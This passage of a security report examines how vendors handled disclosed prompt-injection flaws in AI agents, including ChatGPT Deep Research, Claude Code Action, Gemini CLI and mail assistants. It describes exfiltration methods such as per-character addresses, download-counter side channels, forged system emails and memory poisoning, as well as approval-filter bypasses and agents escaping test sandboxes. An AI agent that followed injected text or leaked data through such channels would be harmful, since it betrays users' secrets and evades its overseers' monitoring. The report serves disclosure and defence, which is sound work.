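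Automatic updates can shorten the delay considerably. According to GCVE (2025), Claude Code users with standard automatic updates received the DNS fix after its release, and Anthropic had since retired versions before 1.0.24. Few users should therefore have stayed exposed for long. Amazon Q users, by contrast, had to restart or upgrade the plugin, and AWS did not prompt them with an advisory until October.

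Users who update also need to know which version is safe. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a 2026 flaw in Amazon Q that let a malicious project run code as soon as a programmer opened it, and lists version 1.65.0 of the underlying language server as the fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* covers that flaw and a second one, and lists 1.69.0 as the fix. Someone who updated only to 1.65.0 might still be exposed to the second flaw.

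Customers may have work to do even when the vendor hosts the agents. In October 2026 Zenity Labs published a chain of flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform where companies run their own agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Decoder, describes how injected text made one public agent fetch its temporary Amazon credentials from an internal address and reveal them. By default, those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so an attacker could read their conversations, download their code and change their memories.

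The summary gives no report date or fix date. It advises companies to restrict their agents' permissions and to require a stricter version of the internal credential service for new deployments. If AWS changed only the defaults for new agents, existing ones would stay exposed until each customer made those changes.

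## Which failure classes stayed open

A fix date shows when one reported attack stopped working, but a slightly different attack may still work. For example, OpenAI has blocked ways of leaking data from ChatGPT several times since 2023, and researchers have kept finding new ones.

### A test for "closed"

A report can end in one of four ways:

- Example blocked: the reported attack fails, but a variant works, or nobody has shown that variants fail.
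- Route removed: the product no longer does the thing the attack relied on, so rewording the attack doesn't help.
- Acknowledged but unfixed: the vendor accepts that the failure is real, and the attack still works.
- Ruled intended: the vendor decides that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability, or that it won't fix it.

A failure is closed only if the vendor removes the route the attack used. Suppose an assistant leaks data by loading an image from an attacker's server. Blocking that server leaves the failure open, because the attacker can rent another one. The vendor closes it by stopping the chat window from loading any images from outside addresses, so the attacker needs a different way to get the data out.

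Only evidence about variants can show whether a vendor removed the route to a failure or just blocked the reported example. This evidence could be a description of the change or a researcher's failed attempts to get around it. Without such evidence, it is safer to assume that the vendor only blocked the example. Reports that a vendor never answers have no outcome and should be counted separately.

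The table below is this report's own classification, based on the latest dated evidence for each class. Some of that evidence is more than a year old, so vendors may have made repairs since then.

| Failure class | Outcome | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks through images in a chat | Route removed in most of the products tested in 2023 and 2024 | Microsoft ruled a new case not a vulnerability, November 2025 |
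| Leaks through links the user clicks | Ruled intended | Google declined to fix one in Gemini, October 2025 |
| Leaks through web addresses an agent opens | Example blocked, perhaps route removed for links in emails | OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT, December 2025 |
| Instructions in invisible characters | Route removed in Amazon Q and Amp, acknowledged but unfixed in Jules | August 2025 |
| Agents changing their own settings | Example blocked | Kiro asked for confirmation in only one of its two modes, August 2025 |
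| Commands that get past an approval filter | Example blocked, many times | OpenClaw's filter advisories, up to April 2026 |
| Unattended coding agents that read outsiders' text | Example blocked at Anthropic, redesign at Google, partial change at OpenAI | August 2026 |
| Project files that start tools after one approval | Ruled intended, by inference | Four coding tools behaved this way, May 2026 |
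| Mail agents that believe forged system messages | Acknowledged by 22 of 67 vendors, repairs unknown | *Your Mailbox Is Mine* |
| Agents leaving a test environment | Example blocked | OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the day of a repair, July 2026 |
| Indirect prompt injection itself | Acknowledged but unfixed | OpenAI's test results, October 2026 |

No class is closed in every product. Vendors made the most progress with images and invisible characters, probably because an ordinary program can recognise both without understanding the surrounding text. Most other classes require judging what a command, link or message will do.

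### ChatGPT's link check and later leaks

In December 2023 OpenAI began checking web addresses before ChatGPT loaded images from them. A year later Tenable got past the check with addresses on bing.com. According to the log in Tenable's advisory, OpenAI confirmed receipt on the day of the report, 10 December 2024, and added another person to the conversation on 3 January. Tenable asked for an update six times, the last on 4 March 2025, 84 days after the report. The log records no ruling and no fix, so Tenable's report has no outcome under the test.

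In September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced the next leak, ShadowLeak. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that could read a user's Gmail. An attacker sent an email containing instructions in tiny or white text, and the agent followed them when it went through the inbox. The user's browser had sent out the data in the earlier image leaks, but in ShadowLeak OpenAI's servers sent it, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network couldn't detect the leak.

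Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, six or seven weeks later, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). After the patch, ChatGPT no longer added anything to a web address before opening it. This blocked the reported attack, which had put the stolen data at the end of an address.

Radware got around this within weeks. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes how Radware's second attack, ZombieAgent, supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT only had to open them, unchanged, in an order that spelled out the data. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 77 to 106 days later.

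Johann Rehberger got past the link check in December 2023 by using one address per character. His example had been public for about 21 months when Radware used the same idea on a different part of ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not explain the December 2025 repair, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, an aggregator's summary, says that ChatGPT may no longer open links that come from emails, with some exceptions. If so, this repair is stronger than the previous one because it restricts links by their source, however the attacker writes them. But ZombieAgent also worked through files that users uploaded, and the summary doesn't mention those.

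Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) adds that an attack could plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the agent leak data again in later conversations. The attack could also collect addresses from the mailbox and forward the malicious email to them. Restricting links doesn't delete rules already planted, so a full repair would also have to cover the memory.

### Claude Code Action, patch after patch

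Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically in GitHub projects, where it can sort bug reports and review proposed changes. On a public project, strangers write much of what it reads. Microsoft (2026) notes that the machine running such a workflow may also hold cloud credentials and software publishing keys. An attacker's text and the project's secrets can therefore be on the same machine with no person supervising.

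Elad Meged of Novee Security found three flaws in it, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. The most complete account is by Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*:

1. Anthropic ran 23 checks for dangerous commands. The checks treated one option of the program Git as harmless text, but Git treated it as the location of a program to run. Anthropic responded by taking away the agent's access to the command line.
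2. Meged then got secrets out using commands that only read files, which the agent could run without approval.
3. After the next patch, he used the public download counters on Hugging Face. The agent never contacted a server belonging to the attacker, who could read the secret from changes in the counters.

Anthropic gave the last flaw the number CVE-2026-54316 and fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.163, according to Thai Red Cross' *Claude Code และ Gemini CLI มีช่องโหว่ที่ทำให้ GitHub Issue สามารถเข้าถึงความลับของ CI Workflow ได้* (2026).

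The counters leaked data much as ZombieAgent's addresses did, one character at a time, through requests that each looked harmless. An agent can leak data this way through almost any choice that an outsider can observe. Vendors can block the channels they know about, but they can't easily list every possible channel.

Other researchers also found flaws in the same tool in early 2026. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found that an attacker could take over some public projects by opening a single bug report. Anthropic's own project used the same setup, so malicious code could have spread from there to everyone using the tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days but kept strengthening the defences through the spring. Tenable reported another flaw in February. With Meged's three, that makes at least five findings from three finders, unless some overlap.

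Google responded to Meged differently from OpenAI. It redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended, even though the change broke existing setups. Meged preferred Google's response because the company had described the issue as a design problem. He told Help Net Security that a later component should check whether something is safe instead of relying on an earlier component's decision.

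In OpenAI's case, an agent could write instructions into a file in one stage of a job, and a second stage with more privileges then loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI separated the two stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities have been patched, but the Thai Red Cross bulletin says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received neither a product patch nor a CVE. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. OpenAI therefore seems to have fixed only its own project, leaving customers to fix their own workflows.

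The filters that approve commands have a similar history. Eight of the 18 Claude Code advisories listed earlier concern commands that got past a check. One of them, dated 3 February 2026 in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6466* (2026), covers a parsing error that let the `find` command run untrusted code. Amazon had fixed a flaw in Amazon Q that involved the same command in July 2025.

### Refusals and unanswered reports

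*Takedown* (2025) includes a status for each of the 15 issues that Lee and colleagues reported in coding agents:

| Status | Issues |
|---|---|
| Fixed, with a CVE | 2 |
| Duplicate of another report | 3 |
| Reported, no outcome given | 10 |

The paper's text counts only two duplicates but the list has three, so there is a small error somewhere. Vendors had already patched one of the three, a leak through diagrams. They had therefore definitely fixed three of the 15 issues (20%). No later outcome for the ten reported issues is publicly known, partly because the agents are still unnamed.

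The 15 also leave out every issue that a vendor ruled was intended behavior. Including those would push the fixed share below 20%, but Lee and colleagues don't say how many there were. They explain that vendors' rules often excluded attacks that begin with a user action. They think the issues still matter, because the user only has to do something ordinary, such as searching the web or downloading a project.

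Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, contacted many more vendors, all connected with assistants that manage email. Older attacks, which simply tell the agent to do something else, worked in 4.58% to 8.13% of their trials. They then made emails look like fault messages from the mail system, so that forwarding or deleting mail seemed like necessary maintenance. These emails worked in 353 of 480 controlled trials (74%) and hijacked all 63 of the real applications they tested, after fewer than two attempts on average.

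Wu and colleagues disclosed the problem to 67 vendors. Twenty-two (33%) formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four major frameworks for building such agents, and the flaws received 16 CVE numbers. The other 45 may have rejected the report, missed it or still been investigating. Vendors that acknowledged the risk did not necessarily fix it, and the published totals don't include how many vendors fixed anything.

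Google and Microsoft both answered Checkmarx, the security company that published *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*. Checkmarx told Google about a one-click leak in Gemini. The assistant writes an ordinary link with private data in its address, and the data goes to the attacker when the user clicks. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but wrote in its reply that the issue wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug. A vendor could hold both views, but a real attack could change only the judgement about severity. A problem that is infeasible to fix stays open however much harm it does.

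Checkmarx reported a zero-click leak through images in Copilot Chat. Microsoft closed the case after 20 days without a fix, saying the attack needed several unusual user actions, did not work reliably and came with warnings. Yet Microsoft and GitHub had restricted images in three other cases in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft's ruling did not cover the one-click version with links, which Checkmarx only assumed Microsoft would also refuse to fix.

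Google has also been inconsistent. It accepted Rehberger's 2024 report on invisible characters as a valid bug but told the firm FireTail that a similar problem in Gemini was not a security bug. A census that classified Google by only one of these replies would get the other case wrong.

### One press of the Enter key

The dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to tools, is about what counts as approval. A program called a server provides each tool and can run on the user's own machine. When it does, the coding agent starts it by running a command from a configuration file. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project may get the configuration file with it.

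Adversa, a security company, tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, which all ask whether the user trusts a newly opened folder. In all four, "yes" was the default answer, and a malicious project could approve and start its own server as soon as the user accepted. Serge Malenkovich of Adversa, quoted by Fixed Intel, called this "a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs".

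Four of the 18 Anthropic advisories listed earlier concern projects that could run code or steal keys before the trust prompt, or could skip the prompt. Anthropic treated all four as vulnerabilities, but the same actions seem to count as normal use once the user has agreed. This is an inference from the shared default, and the protocol's maintainers may disagree.

Anthropic did fix a flaw in a tool that runs with no user present to confirm each server. Tenable reported in February 2026 that Claude Code Action automatically approved every MCP server in a project. An outsider could propose a code change that included their own server, and the server would start when someone with the right privileges triggered the tool. Version 1.0.78 fixed this, but the behaviour Adversa described in the desktop tools was still in place in May.

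### Why injection itself persists

Most of these classes arise because the model treats a stranger's text as a reason to act. The model receives instructions and outside content as one text. TWiT.tv's *Can AI Ever Be Secure?* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of the podcast *Security Now*, adds that labels in this text mark who is speaking. Training makes the model likely to respect the labels, but no separate program enforces them.

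A language model uses the whole text to predict what comes next. It can't summarise an email unless the email's contents affect its answer. The difficulty is letting outside text influence the model's answers but not its actions.

Wu and colleagues express an agent's choice of action as a function, which in simplified notation is:

a = π(P, I, M, E, Ω)

Here a is the next action, P the developer's instructions, I the user's request, M the mail the agent has read, and Ω the tools it can use. E is the agent's belief about the state of the mailbox, for example that it is full. The agent infers E from everything it has read, including M, rather than getting it from the mail system, so an attacker who controls one email can change what the agent believes about the whole mailbox.

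This makes the problem broader than models failing to separate instructions from data, which is how it is usually described. A false message that the mailbox is full is data, and a model that separated the two perfectly might still act on it. Wu and colleagues found that most existing defences failed against the attack, but their own prototype blocked it effectively by checking the mailbox's real state before acting.

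Developers also retrain their models on successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers an experiment that shows how this can go wrong. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attackers against a small model, Qwen3-4B, then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes. They tested both copies on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable, using three attacks that neither copy had seen.

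| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks hijacked, out of 560 | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining, out of 40 | 19 hijacked | 11 hijacked |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model was trained on those tricks thousands of times and learned little else. Retraining had blocked individual examples but left the failure class open. The test was small, and a large commercial model might respond differently.

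The same researchers built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on a public test. The improvement was large, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still got through on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

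### Whether developers expect a solution

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. In the same post, quoted by Fortune (2025), it conceded that the agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface". But TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* also quotes OpenAI's view that responding rapidly to new attacks could keep reducing the harm over time.

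Its later test results fit that outlook. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports figures that OpenAI published on 7 October 2026. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, the kind that matter most for agents. At a failure rate of 2.87%, an attacker making 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-6 Astra had done better a month earlier, but the tests may have differed.

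Anthropic's latest results for browsing, described earlier, were better still, though the company has called even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. According to the strategy document that Checkmarx quotes, Google relies on several layers of defence, such as blocking external images and removing known malicious links. A link to a new malicious site can get through until the site is on Google's list.

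Outside the companies, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of the architecture in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Nobody has shown a general solution, though none of this proves that one is impossible. It would be unwise to design a product that depends on one arriving soon.

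### Judging the vendors' reasons

Unattended coding agents take text from strangers, and no person reviews each step. Vendors often argue that the user approved the action, but that argument fails for these agents. Anthropic seems to have accepted this when it fixed the flaw that Tenable reported.

The argument is stronger for the trust prompt. People who open a project in a conventional code editor also have to decide whether to let it run programs, and a coding agent that never ran anything would be of little use. But approval means little if people don't know what they are approving, and Anthropic once published an advisory because its own warning was unclear about this. A vendor can reasonably call the launch of a server intended. The prompt's default answer is harder to defend, since changing it would add one keypress per project.

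Vendors can say that their products need permission to provide links and handle email. Google has a fairly strong case on the one-click leak, because an assistant that couldn't provide links would be much less useful. Checkmarx itself accepted Google's answer as long as users receive a warning about the risk. The case is weaker for mail agents, which have to read mail but don't have to delete or forward it without checking anything first. Wu and colleagues showed that a check can work, and Radware recommends separating the permission to read from the permission to act.

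No complete defence against injection exists, but vendors sometimes apply that claim too widely. Image leaks can be stopped with an ordinary rule about which addresses the chat window may contact. Microsoft's refusal is therefore the least convincing in this group, even if the attack was unreliable, since an attack that works only sometimes still exposes some people.

The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison with scams because companies can train people to recognise scams, while only OpenAI can repair its model. OpenAI is probably right that the problem will last, but The Decoder is right that OpenAI has to deal with it, since users can't learn to spot white text on a white background.

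Vendors and finders mostly agree that command-filter failures are real, and vendors patch them, often within weeks. But as with OpenClaw's filter, each patch covers only one way of writing a command. Lee and colleagues suggest running agents in an isolated environment, so that a command that gets past the filter can do less damage. They acknowledge drawbacks, including extra setup and sometimes blocking network access that the agent legitimately needs. Isolation can also fail, and one of the 2026 Claude Code advisories concerns an escape from the sandbox itself.
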